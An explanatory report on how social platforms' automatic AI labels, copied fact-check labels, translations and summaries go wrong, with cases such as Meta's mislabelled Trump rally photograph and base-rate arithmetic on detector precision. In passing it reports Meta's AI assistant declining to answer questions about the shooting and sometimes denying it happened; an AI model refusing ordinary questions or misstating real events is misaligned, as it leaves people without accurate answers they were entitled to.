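# Errors in automatic labels, translations and summaries on social platforms, and human review as a safeguard

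## What platforms add to posts automatically, and how errors are counted

In July 2025, Meta's automatic translation turned a condolence message from Siddaramaiah, chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, into an announcement of his own death, as Orie reported in *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death*.

For most of their history, the large social platforms mainly displayed what their users wrote. They now also add text of their own, such as a notice that a photograph is altered or made with AI, a country name on a profile, a translation in place of the original, or a short description of a video. Software writes or selects most of this text, and usually nobody at the company reads it before the public does. When the text is wrong, the platform itself has published something false, which may be about a head of government, a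 public agency or a film star with millions of followers. The obvious safeguard is human review, in which a person checks the text before or after it appears. Whether that can work depends on what kind of text the software produces and how often it is wrong.

### Five kinds of automatic text

Copied warning labels involve the least writing. A fact-checker or moderator judges one image and attaches a fixed phrase to it, such as "altered photo". Software then uses near-duplicate matching to compare new uploads with a library of judged images, and puts the same phrase on any close match. It never checks whether the new picture is altered. In February 2024, Meta's Oversight Board, the outside panel that hears appeals against the company's moderation decisions, asked for this kind of copying. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the Board wanted labels on misleading AI-altered media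 to cover every identical copy across Meta's platforms.

AI-content labels, such as "AI info" on Facebook and Instagram or "Made with AI" on X, can rest on three inputs: the creator's own declaration, information stored in the file, and the score of a model trained to recognise AI-made pictures or sound. Much of the stored information follows C2PA, an industry standard for recording in a file how somebody made and edited it. All the big platforms now run some version of this:

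- YouTube adds a label on its own initiative when a creator used YouTube's AI tools, when the file contains C2PA data, or when internal systems detect AI, as YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* sets out. The detection systems are recent. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) dates their introduction to May 2026.
- TikTok combines creators' labels, detection models and C2PA data. By November 2025 these had helped it label more than 1.3 billion videos, according to TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025). It was also starting to hide watermarks in AI-made videos, and a year later it opened a public tool that checks a file for them, which Hutchinson described in *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* (2026).
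- Meta began labelling in May 2024, on the strength of creators' declarations and standard AI markers in image files.
- X adds "Made with AI" automatically and is developing a version that gives reasons for the label, as Hutchinson reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026).

Platforms can also use file data to mark a video as real. YouTube uses it for a notice that reads "Captured with a camera", so an error there would present a fake as real.

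Account labels describe the person or organisation behind the posts. Since November 2025, X has shown a country or region on profiles, inferred from technical signals about how the account connects. Some other account labels depend on the creator. Social Media Today reported that Instagram's "AI creator" tag appears when the creator switches it on, whereas Instagram adds "AI info" to single posts whenever it detects AI tools. Facebook is renaming its equivalent tag "AI-generated Page" and will limit the reach of Pages that regularly show an AI-generated person without it, according to Hutchinson's *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (2026).

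Automatic translation turns a user's sentence into one in the reader's language, which most readers then treat as the user's own. X made this the default in April 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Grok, the language model X uses, now translates posts in any language for users worldwide. Readers can tap "Show original", but they can switch the feature off only one language at a time, according to a PiunikaWeb guide (2026). Instagram and Facebook also translate automatically.

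Automatic summaries leave the most room for error because a language model writes new sentences about a post, a video or a whole trending topic. X began using Grok to summarize trending topics in 2024. McMahon wrote in *TikTok scales back AI-generated video descriptions after absurd errors* that some TikTok users saw "AI overviews" when they opened a video's full caption, and that one overview described a celebrity as a fruit. TikTok had tested the feature with only some users in the United States and the Philippines before limiting it to product suggestions in May 2026, according to Ada Derana's *TikTok scales back AI-generated video descriptions after absurd errors* (2026).

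### Whose falsehood it is, and what it costs

If a user uploads a forged photograph of a minister taking a bribe, the user has made a false claim and the platform has at most failed to catch it. But the platform itself makes a false claim when it labels a genuine photograph of the minister "Made with AI". An error can also come from both, for example when a platform's summary of a trending topic repeats a rumour that users started.

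Authorship matters partly because it determines who can remove the words. A minister's press office can delete its own post, but it often has no control over the sentence the platform adds underneath. A blogger's experiments, reported in Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026), found no way for users to remove a label that X had added automatically. YouTube lets creators overrule a mistaken detection in most cases. The exceptions are labels based on C2PA data, YouTube's own AI tools or a manual review, so a human reviewer's mistaken label is harder to remove than a detector's.

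Labelling a post is also milder than removing it, at least in principle, because the post stays up and readers can judge it for themselves. Meta moved towards labels after a case that began in May 2023, when a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, looped to suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta's automated system dismissed a report about the clip, and a human reviewer agreed. The Oversight Board found that the clip broke no rule, since nobody had used AI to alter it, but recommended that Meta label misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it. Čejková (2026), in *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, interprets Meta's rules since then as a broader move from removal to labelling, which leaves more of the responsibility with users.

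During 2026, platforms have begun to tie penalties to the same detections that produce labels. On 2 December Facebook and Instagram announced that they would stop recommending realistic AI-made posts whose creators had not declared them. The penalty is for the missing declaration, and a label does not itself reduce a post's visibility, as Sunnetci reported in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (2026). If a press office's genuine photograph sets off the detector, the office has two ways to get it recommended again on Facebook: request a review, or declare that the picture was made with AI. The declaration would be false, but it may well be the quicker route, and the platform's error would then appear as the office's own disclosure.

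In March 2026, X began suspending users from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they post AI-made videos of armed conflict without saying so. It identifies these posts through file metadata, other technical signals or Community Notes, which are context notes that users write and rate (404 Media, 2026). On YouTube, a label alone still affects neither recommendations nor earnings.

### Why official and influential accounts matter

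An official account is one run by or for a government, public body or office-holder, and an influential account is any with a very large audience. The most obvious reason to treat errors on these accounts separately is their reach. In 29 days of October 2024, Meta counted more than 360 million Facebook items with an "AI info" label that users saw, and more than 380 billion views of those labels, or roughly 1,050 views per item. A wrong label on one post with 20 million views is therefore seen about as many times as wrong labels on 19,000 average items, but a count of mistaken posts would record it as one error.

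Users clicked or otherwise acted on a Facebook label about 26 million times in the same period, or about once in every 15,000 views. Almost everyone therefore sees only the label's two words, not any explanation behind them.

Official accounts also have authority regardless of audience size. People act on what a ministry or a flood agency publishes, and journalists quote it without a second source. Siddaramaiah, writing about his own case, called faulty translation "especially dangerous when it comes to official communication" in a post quoted in The Week's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025). According to CNN (2025), his office's letter to Meta stressed the sensitivity of public communication from someone who holds a constitutional office.

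How much harm an error does depends on the wording. A clumsy but faithful translation of an agency's holiday greetings harms nobody, but markets can react to a single sentence. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and US share prices dropped for several minutes. No platform wrote that post, but traders who respond to a false post in seconds would presumably also respond to a false translation of a central banker's words. In diplomacy, one mistranslated verb could do damage, for example if "we will consider" reaches foreign readers as "we will". And an AI label on a genuine photograph of a failing dam gives people downstream a reason to stay at home.

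### Precision, recall and the threshold

A detector normally gives each post a score, and the platform picks a threshold, the score above which the system acts on its own. A false positive is a label on a post that does not deserve it. A false negative is a post that deserves a label and does not get one. Two ratios describe the result:

- precision = right labels ÷ all labels
- recall = right labels ÷ all posts that deserved a label

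People often use "accuracy" for different measures, which hides how many of a detector's labels are wrong. Suppose 0.1% of 100 million posts are fake, and a detector catches 99% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine posts. It labels 99,000 of the 100,000 fakes, but also 999,000 of the 99.9 million genuine posts. Only 99,000 of its 1,098,000 labels are right, so its precision, the share of labels that are correct, is about 9%, even though it classifies 99% of all posts correctly.

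Nothing is wrong with the detector. Genuine posts outnumber fakes by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them swamps the correct detections. In general, if *b* is the share of posts that are fake (the base rate), *r* the recall and *f* the share of genuine posts wrongly flagged, then

precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With the same detector and a base rate of 10%, precision rises to about 92%. With a base rate of 0.01% it falls to about 1%. A vendor's test on an even mix of real and fake pictures, where this detector would score 99% precision, therefore says very little about its performance on a live platform. The same goes for differences between groups of accounts. If a particular ministry almost never posts AI-made pictures, nearly every AI label that a detector puts on its posts will be wrong, even though the detector treats the ministry exactly as it treats everyone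 else. (Some governments post such pictures often, and for them the sum comes out differently.)

Raising the threshold makes the system label only the posts it scores highest. Suppose that at a stricter setting the detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags one genuine post in 10,000. These figures are invented, but the direction of the trade is general:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
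|---|---|---|
| Fakes labelled | 99,000 | 80,000 |
| Fakes missed | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Genuine posts labelled | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Recall | 99% | 80% |
| Precision | 9% | 89% |

The platform avoids 989,010 false labels and misses 19,000 more fakes, or about 52 false labels avoided for each extra miss. That trade is probably worthwhile for holiday photographs, but less clearly so if a missed fake shows a president declaring war. Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once; that takes a better detector. To get 99 labels in 100 right at a recall of 99%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine post in 100,000. At one minute each, checking the 1,098,000 labels in the first example would take 18,300 hours, so platforms have to choose which posts people review.

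Reviewers can measure precision by checking a random sample of labelled posts. Appeals are a poor substitute, because many people with a wrong label never file one. Recall is harder to measure because somebody has to find the fakes that the system missed. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 posts contains only about ten fakes, including those the system caught. Instagram acknowledges that its detection cannot identify every AI-made post, but does not say how many it misses. Meta and TikTok have published the number of labels applied, but no error rates. If 1% of Facebook's 360 million labelled items had the wrong label, that would be 3.6 million items. The true share could be well above or below 1%, partly because many of the labels came from creators' own declarations rather than a detector.

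Translations and summaries should be measured by faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports everything in the output. Precision and recall, as used above, do not apply to a system that translates every foreign-language post, because it does not choose which posts to translate. Evaluators can score a sample and report the share of unfaithful outputs, but this gives a wrong tense the same weight as a report of a death that never happened. For an official account, the useful figure would be the rate of errors that change who did what or whether it happened at all. A system can do well on the overall measure and still do badly on this one.

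## How a warning label is copied to the wrong post

In April 2020, Facebook put warning labels on about 50 million pieces of COVID-19 content, based on roughly 7,500 articles by fact-checkers, according to its *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020). With an average of more than 6,000 labels per article, the fact-checkers could have seen only a tiny fraction of those posts, and software selected the rest.

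Platforms have used two methods to copy a label to many posts. A keyword rule attaches a notice to every post that contains a certain word or hashtag, and it fails when people use the word to talk about something else. Near-duplicate matching copies a label to images that closely resemble a labeled one, and it can fail because a doctored photograph closely resembles the original.

### Labels triggered by words

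In June 2020 Twitter, now X, was labelling tweets that blamed COVID-19 on 5G phone masts, a conspiracy theory that had led people in Britain to set masts on fire. On 26 June users noticed the same label on harmless tweets containing words such as "5G", "oxygen" and "frequency". Gizmodo collected examples, including tweets about a scuba diver who breathed too often and ran short of oxygen, and about streaming Oxygen, a television channel. Users began posting such sentences as a game, to set off the filter. "Oxygen" probably triggered the label because some believers in the theory thought 5G removed oxygen from the air, though Twitter did not confirm this.

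Twitter told Vice that it preferred labelling too much to labelling too little, in effect choosing a low threshold. By noon it had apparently loosened the rule, and the filter then ignored even some tweets that resembled the conspiracy theory. Leskin (2020) reported in *Twitter has apologized for slapping a COVID-19 label on tweets about 5G* that the labels already placed on harmless tweets were still there the following Monday afternoon. Somebody has to withdraw such labels separately, because changing a faulty rule does not remove the labels it has produced.

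TikTok's COVID-19 labels are the best-measured case. *Learn the Facts About COVID-19* (Ling, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2022) examined about 41,600 videos found by searching TikTok for 26 pandemic-related hashtags in May 2021. About 46% had a warning label. The share was 99% among videos tagged #coronavirus but 10% among those tagged #mask, which suggests that TikTok had picked certain hashtags and labelled nearly every video that used them.

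The researchers then drew 500 videos at random and discarded those that were unavailable or not in English. Of the remaining 365, only 222 were about COVID-19 at all, since uploaders often add popular hashtags to attract viewers. The researchers judged whether each of the 222 contained misinformation or other harmful material and so deserved a label. Their counts give this table:

| | TikTok labelled it | TikTok did not |
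|---|---|---|
| Misleading or harmful | 20 | 17 |
| Harmless | 83 | 102 |

The paper reports false positives as 37.3%, which is 83 of all 222 videos. But only 20 of the 103 labels were on misleading videos, so precision was about 19%. TikTok labelled 54% of the misleading videos (the recall) and 45% of the harmless ones, so viewers could learn very little from the label about whether to trust a video.

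This test may be unfair, because it assumes that the label was a warning about misinformation. The wording was "Learn the facts about COVID-19" or "Learn more about COVID-19 vaccines", and TikTok may have wanted a link to reliable information under every video on the subject. In that case, the 83 labels on harmless videos were correct, and the errors were the labels on 33 of the 143 videos that had nothing to do with COVID-19. By this standard, 103 of the 136 labels were correct, a precision of about 76%.

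Viewers could not tell which meaning TikTok intended. One of the 83 harmless videos came from the World Health Organization's official account. The video warned that young people could catch the virus and might need hospital treatment, and TikTok told its viewers to learn the facts. Some may have taken this as a helpful link, and others as a sign that TikTok doubted the WHO.

The sample was small and skewed towards popular videos. The two coders also agreed less about which videos deserved a label than about anything else in their coding scheme. On a trial set of 50 videos, their kappa was 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One of them then coded the rest alone.

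An older case may not have involved words. On 15 April 2019, people watching live news coverage of the Notre-Dame cathedral fire on YouTube saw an encyclopaedia extract about the September 11 attacks below the video. YouTube had introduced such panels the year before to counter conspiracy theories and was showing "tens of millions" of them a week, according to *YouTube Served Notre-Dame Livestreams With Text About 9/11 Terrorism Attacks* (Bergen, 2019). This panel instead implied a link between the fire and terrorism. YouTube blamed its algorithm and switched the panels off for streams of the fire.

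YouTube's statement did not explain what triggered the panels. Bergen wrote that the software had mistaken the smoke for footage from 2001, but Axios' *YouTube's bogus Notre Dame-9/11 connection* (2019) presented visual resemblance as only one possible cause. A simple keyword rule seems unlikely, because 9to5Google noticed that the affected streams from the broadcaster France 24 had generic titles and descriptions that did not mention the fire.

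### Labels copied by resemblance

Facebook's copying of fact-checks began with web links. In one early case a French fact-checker debunked the claim that pricking a stroke patient's finger with a needle can save their life, and Facebook then found more than 1,400 links to the same claim, as Facebook's *Seeing the Truth* (2018) recounts. Pictures are harder, because every screenshot or crop produces a different file. The software therefore has to look for resemblance:

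1. A fact-checker rates one picture, for example as "Altered".
2. A neural network converts the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that similar pictures get similar lists. Some systems use a short string of bits, called a perceptual hash, for the same purpose.
3. The software converts each new upload in the same way and measures its distance from the rated pictures.
4. If the distance is below a threshold, the software adds the label.

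By 2020 Facebook's version, SimSearchNet, was checking every image uploaded to Facebook and Instagram, billions a day. Its successor, SimSearchNet++, could also recognise a picture after cropping, blurring or a screenshot, according to Facebook's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020). Meta later said the system compared uploads with hundreds of millions of pictures already found to break its rules.

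A common measure of distance between two embeddings *x* and *y*, each with *n* numbers, is the straight-line distance:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = √[(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + (*xₙ* − *yₙ*)²]

For perceptual hashes, the distance is usually the number of bits that differ.

Suppose a forger has changed the faces in a news photograph, and a fact-checker has rated the result as altered. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and no single one stands for faces. In this invented example there are four, and only the fourth responds to facial expressions:

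| Upload | Embedding | Distance from the rated fake | Deserves the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fake, unchanged | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | 0 | Yes |
| The real photograph | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.46) | 0.04 | No |
| The fake, compressed again | (0.53, 0.46, 0.50, 0.50) | 0.05 | Yes |
| The fake, as a screenshot | (0.56, 0.58, 0.50, 0.50) | 0.10 | Yes |
| The fake, cropped | (0.62, 0.41, 0.58, 0.50) | 0.17 | Yes |
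| An unrelated photograph | (0.10, 0.80, 0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | No |

With a threshold of 0.20, the software finds every copy of the fake but also labels the real photograph. With a threshold of 0.03, it does not label the real photograph but misses every compressed, captured or cropped copy. No threshold in between works, because the real photograph is closer to the fake than any of those copies are.

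Real systems are prone to this because people crop and blur pictures to escape detection, so engineers train the network to disregard those changes. Cropping and blurring affect almost every pixel, but a new mouth on a face in the background affects very few. The distance measures how much two pictures differ, and a forger can reverse a picture's meaning with a very small difference.

Facebook knew about the problem by May 2020, when its article included a picture that looked almost the same as a false one but should not get the label, because the text on its banner contained no misinformation. By November, SimSearchNet++ was also using optical character recognition, which reads the words in an image, to verify matches between pictures containing text. This can catch a changed banner but doesn't help when the forger has changed only the faces.

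### The photograph of Donald Trump

On 13 July 2024 a bullet grazed Donald Trump's ear at a campaign rally in Pennsylvania, and Evan Vucci of the Associated Press photographed him with his fist raised among Secret Service agents. A doctored version in which the agents were smiling soon circulated online. According to PetaPixel's *Facebook Mistook a Real Trump Assassination Photo As Fake*, *USA Today* published a fact-check of the doctored picture on 15 July. Meta correctly labelled that picture, but its software then copied the label to Vucci's real photograph.

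Fox Business' *Facebook admits 'mistake' in censoring iconic Trump assassination attempt photo* reports that the notice called the picture an "altered photo" and said fact-checkers had reviewed "a similar photo" and found it misleadingly altered. Fact-checkers had reviewed a similar photo, but the heading was false because this picture was real. People who shared the real photograph also read that Facebook might show their posts to fewer people if they repeatedly shared false information.

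Meta apologised on 29 July and said it had fixed the error. Kaplan, then Meta's vice president for global policy, wrote in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* that the company's technology adds a fact-checker's label to content that is the same or almost exactly the same as the post that was checked, and that the two pictures were only "subtly (although importantly) different". Kaplan denied any bias but didn't say how many posts were affected. The explanation is believable, because a matching system of this kind would make the same mistake with a photograph of any politician.

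The day after the apology, Trump wrote on Truth Social that Facebook had "wrongly censored" the photograph, accused Meta and Google of trying to rig the election and urged supporters to "GO AFTER" both companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rails against Big Tech censoring information about assassination attempt*. That Friday, Trump said in a television interview that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had phoned to apologise. Meta's spokesman repeated that Zuckerberg was not endorsing a candidate but did not comment further, according to Wagner (2024) in *Trump says Mark Zuckerberg called to apologize about photo of assassination attempt*.

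It is hard to say how much of the anger was about the label. In the same weeks, Meta's AI assistant had declined to answer questions about the shooting and had sometimes denied that it happened, and people were complaining about Google's search suggestions. The Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee opened an investigation on 14 August and gave the assistant and the search suggestions as his reasons (*Comer Seeks Information from Google and Meta on Potential Censorship*, 2024).

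### Where platforms still copy labels

Meta closed its US fact-checking programme in April 2025, about three weeks after it began testing Community Notes there. Americans therefore no longer get copied fact-check labels like the one on Vucci's photograph, although Meta still uses matching software to copy notes.

Fact-checkers still rate posts outside the United States, and nothing in Meta's announcements suggests that it has stopped copying their labels. The current ratings in Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* include "False", "Altered" and "Partly False", which all lead to a label and reduced distribution, and "Missing Context", which generally leads only to a label. If the software wrongly copies an "Altered" label to a genuine photograph, fewer people can end up seeing the post, and those who do may distrust it.

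Meta exempts speech by politicians from fact-checking. This gives a minister some protection, but the rule does not mention public agencies, and it would not cover a film star or a newspaper that posts a real photograph of the minister.

Meta's fact-checking programme is shrinking. On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, but not in Brazil. During the test, the public cannot see the notes and fact-checking continues, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Meta intends to end fact-checking in those countries once it is confident in the notes, but has set no date. Its Oversight Board has urged it not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026).

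The change will probably reduce corrections of claims that professional fact-checkers pick out. Indicator found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Meta replied that it now attaches notes to twice as many US posts a day as it used to attach fact-checks to. Both can be true if users write notes about other claims.

X copies notes too. In 2023 it began letting experienced contributors mark a note as being about an image, so that the note would appear on every post in which X's software recognised that image. X set the matching to "err on the side of precision", according to Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images*, and warned that it would miss some copies. Later that year ProPublica found such gaps in posts about the war between Israel and Hamas, where debunked pictures and videos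 had a note on one post and none on another.

### Keeping the label off the original

Exact matching is the surest way to avoid labeling a real photograph as fake. The software computes a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes completely if even one pixel changes, and labels only files with the same fingerprint as the fake. It therefore misses screenshots of the fake, which makes it a poor choice for most hoaxes. It seems more reasonable when the fake is a doctored version of an important news photograph, because millions of people may be sharing the original, and a wrong label could lead them to believe that a real event was staged or forged.

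A platform can also use the looser matches without acting on them automatically. Facebook did something similar in 2020 with posts that repeated a debunked claim in new words or pictures. Its software flagged the posts for fact-checkers, who made the decision.

Another remedy is to store the original picture along with the fake and label an upload only if it is closer to the fake. Fact-checkers usually find the original when they show that somebody has altered a picture. In the example above, an unedited copy of the real photograph is at distance 0 from the original and 0.04 from the fake, so the platform would easily leave it unlabelled. If somebody crops the real photograph in the same way as the fake in the table, its embedding becomes (0.62, 0.41, 0.58, 0.46), which is 0.170 from the original and 0.175 from the fake, so the margin shrinks from 0.04 to about 0.005.

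More generally, if the forgery moves the embedding by *s* and later editing moves it by *c* in an unrelated direction, the margin is √(*c*² + *s*²) − *c*, which shrinks as *c* grows. A list of originals would therefore work well for the clean files that news agencies and ministries tend to post, but badly for a cropped screenshot of a screenshot.

A person needs to review those doubtful cases. Reviewers couldn't approve every copy individually, but they don't need to, because most copies of a picture are identical or nearly so. A single decision about Vucci's photograph could have covered all the undoctored copies.

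When Meta's software finds identical or nearly identical posts within the same app, Meta now asks contributors whether a Community Note belongs on those posts too, and copies it only if enough of them agree, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. X's 2023 design relied on the contributor who marked the note as being about the image, before the software had found any matches. Meta's approach is safer for a case like the Trump photograph, provided that contributors see the matched picture as well as the first one.

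Contributors could still miss the difference between a real photograph and a fake one. Facebook's engineers wrote in 2020 that people may struggle to see at a glance how two near-copies differ, and a contributor who has just read that a photograph is fake will not be looking for a real one. Showing the two pictures side by side, with the changed areas marked, would help.

More specific wording would also help. "Altered photo" looks equally plausible under the fake and the original, and a reader cannot check it. If the label had read "The agents' smiles are fake", anyone who saw it under Vucci's photograph could have noticed that the agents were not smiling.

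## How platforms decide that a picture was made with AI

Platforms add most AI labels without a person judging any picture first, whereas software copies a fact-check only after a person has judged at least one. The labeling software relies on four signals: metadata stored in the file, an invisible watermark in the picture, the uploader's declaration, and the score of a classifier, a model trained to tell AI-made pictures from photographs. These signals concern how the picture was made and don't show whether it misleads anyone.

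### A speck of dust

Meta has relied mainly on metadata to identify still images made with AI. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news organisations, defines a metadata field called Digital Source Type. According to IPTC, pictures from Meta's generator have the value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" in this field, which means that AI made the whole picture. Another value, "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia", is meant for pictures that somebody has edited with generative AI.

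Software can write this field into the file's ordinary metadata, where anyone with a free editing program can add it to a genuine photograph or delete it from a fake. Software can also write it into a C2PA record, which Adobe and others call Content Credentials. The program that creates the record signs it cryptographically. A valid signature shows which software signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but the picture it describes can still be misleading.

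In June 2024 a writer tested which edits set off Instagram's label, then worded "Made with AI", for PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024). One test picture was a photograph of a beach in Turkey:

1. The writer took the photograph on 35mm film, so no AI was involved.
2. In Photoshop, the writer removed a tiny mark from the sky with Generative Fill, a tool that replaces a selected area with AI-made pixels.
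3. Photoshop saved the file. Files edited this way contain C2PA data that names Firefly, Adobe's image generator, and gives a digital source type.
4. Instagram read the file during the upload and put "Made with AI" on the whole photograph.

The information in the file was correct, because AI had made a few of the pixels. Instagram introduced the error in the last step, when it applied a record about a speck to the whole picture.

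A month earlier, the same site had removed a speck from a photograph of Istanbul's Galata Tower. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) reports that using Generative Fill triggered the label, but using Photoshop's older retouching tools did not, although the result looked the same. Pasting the retouched picture into a new document also got rid of the label, presumably because the new file lacked the record.

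The June tests show how little the label had to do with the amount of AI in a picture:

| What PetaPixel uploaded | What AI tools had made or changed | "Made with AI"? |
|---|---|---|
| Beach photograph edited with Generative Fill | One speck | Yes |
| Canal photograph edited with Lightroom's Generative Remove | A lamppost | No |
| Photograph edited with Photoshop's Sky Replacement | The sky | No |
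| Picture from the online version of Stable Diffusion | Everything | No |
| Picture from Meta's own generator | Everything | Yes |
| Screenshot of the picture from Meta's generator | Everything | No |

Adobe told PetaPixel that Generative Remove was still in early access and would add Content Credentials once generally available. A press office that had retouched its photographs the same way for months could therefore start getting AI labels after a software update.

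Metadata is also easily lost. A screenshot doesn't keep the original picture's metadata, and IPTC wrote in February 2024 that uploading a picture to Facebook or another platform was one of the main ways it lost its metadata. Checking metadata works best on people who have nothing to hide, because those who want to deceive can delete it. Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* describes a "cottage industry" of tools and tutorials for doing so.

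### Watermarks, declarations and classifiers

An invisible watermark is harder to remove. The generator changes the picture's pixels in a pattern too faint to see, and a matching detector checks for that pattern. Because the pattern is in the picture itself, it can survive a screenshot or further compression, though heavy editing may destroy it. A detected watermark means that a particular company's tool very probably made or edited the picture. Finding no watermark proves little, because many generators don't add one and a detector can usually detect only its own company's pattern.

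Meta said in February 2024 that it put both metadata and invisible watermarks in its AI pictures. But four months later, Instagram did not label the screenshot in PetaPixel's test, even though Meta's visible mark was still in the corner. Either Instagram was not checking for the invisible watermark or taking the screenshot had destroyed it. Public checking tools have also been unreliable. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors for thirteen AI companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of those detectors.

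Watermarks should rarely turn up by chance in an ordinary photograph. But they can cause the same trouble as metadata if an editing tool adds one to every picture it changes, because the detector would then find a genuine watermark in a photograph that had only a speck removed.

A declaration proves only that somebody chose a setting. Honest uploaders may forget to declare AI content or misunderstand the rule, and a forger has good reason not to declare it. In early 2026 Meta required declarations for realistic video and audio but not for images. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that the rules Meta announced in December also cover realistic images, except those with minimal edits. Accounts that keep posting undeclared AI content will also stop being recommended to new people.

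Classifiers are the only one of the four methods that can detect an AI-made picture with no metadata, no watermark and a dishonest uploader. Engineers train them on large collections of AI-made pictures and photographs, and a high score means that a new picture resembles the AI-made examples. Classifiers can miss AI-made pictures because new generators may leave different traces and compression can erase the familiar ones. They can also mislabel real photographs. A heavily smoothed official portrait, for example, might score high because it has lost the natural noise of a photograph. As the base-rate calculation showed, even a small error rate can produce more wrong labels than right ones on accounts that seldom post AI pictures.

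A classifier's mistakes are also harder to contest. If metadata triggered the label, a press office can find the edit responsible and explain it. A classifier's score doesn't show what triggered the label, so the office can do little except provide the original file and ask a person to review it.

Instagram admits that "our systems may not always get this right". Hutchinson (2026) expects the stricter enforcement described in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* to produce more false positives.

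### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the label "Made with AI" on a scan of an old 35mm film photograph of a basketball game. He suspected that a change to Adobe's cropping tool had caused it, according to PetaPixel's *Meta is ‘Evaluating’ After Backlash Against Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tags*. The Verge's *Meta is incorrectly marking real photos as ‘Made by AI’* reported that he tried to untick the label and could not. A photograph of the Kolkata Knight Riders cricket team celebrating its Indian Premier League title got the same label. Both labels appeared only on mobile devices.

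Other complaints were less clear. The photographer Peter Yan objected to the label on a picture of Mount Fuji and said he had not used generative AI, but he had used a generative tool to remove a rubbish bin. Another photographer got the label after running pictures through an AI program that reduces noise, a routine step in editing, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024). Both photographers had used AI, but Meta's label wrongly suggested that AI had made the pictures.

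At the same time, many pictures made entirely with AI had no label. The heise article *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated* described Facebook groups full of unlabelled, photorealistic pictures of "tiny houses" with impossible staircases and dishwashers under the sink.

Meta replied that it relied on indicators that other companies' tools put into files, and that it wanted its labels to reflect how much AI somebody had used. In July 2024 it changed the label from "Made with AI" to "AI info". Meta later said in *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that even minor edits had triggered the old label, which surprised many creators. It said it chose "AI info" to cover content that people had either made or edited with AI.

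The new wording made many false labels true, although the same photographs still got them. "Made with AI" is false under the beach photograph, while "AI info" only offers information about AI. But the change also made the correct labels less informative. An invented picture of a minister in handcuffs now had the same label as a holiday photograph with a speck removed, and readers had to tap the label to find out more, which hardly anyone on Facebook did.

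Meta did more to fix the error when it later began treating pictures created by AI differently from pictures edited with it. If the file's signals indicate that AI created the picture, "AI info" appears on the post. If they indicate only that somebody edited it with AI, the information is in the post's menu, according to Meta. The beach photograph would have no visible label if Photoshop wrote the right value and Instagram read it correctly.

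This rule has a serious gap, because an edit can be small and still change what a picture means. If a forger uses an AI tool to add a second politician to a genuine photograph of a meeting, the file may well be marked as an edited photograph, and most readers will never open the menu. Adobe's proposal that platforms label only pictures made entirely with AI has the same weakness.

A better test is whether the edit matters. Partnership on AI's *Towards Responsible AI Content* lists noise reduction and colour correction as typical immaterial edits, while an edit that makes someone appear to do or say something they did not is material. It says even colour correction can be material, for example if it changes a politician's skin colour. Metadata records the tool but not the meaning of the change, so this test would be hard to automate. A reviewer who saw the picture before and after the edit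 could often apply it in seconds, and a press office usually has both versions.

Genuine photographs still get AI labels. In September 2026, gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), summarising a report by The Verge, described an "AI Content" label on photographs whose owners had used the background remover in Canva, a design program. Some AI-generated pictures still had no label. Gen-ai.news could not tell whether Instagram had misread metadata or used too sensitive a detector. If users saw the words "AI Content", Instagram had also gone back to describing the whole picture as AI.

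### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-made video of ruined buildings. Text on the video presented it as live footage from Haifa, in northern Israel. The person who posted it was in the Philippines. The page had 161,000 followers, and the video got more than 700,000 views. In March 2026 the Oversight Board ruled that Meta should have labelled the video. Its decision, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, explains in unusual detail why Meta did not.

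Six users reported the video a total of nine times, but Meta's software did not prioritize it for human review. A misinformation classifier sent it to the fact-checkers' queue on the day it appeared, but they never reviewed it. The news agency AFP had rated a very similar video as false, but Meta copies ratings only to identical and nearly identical posts. The Board thought the text on the Facebook version might have prevented a match.

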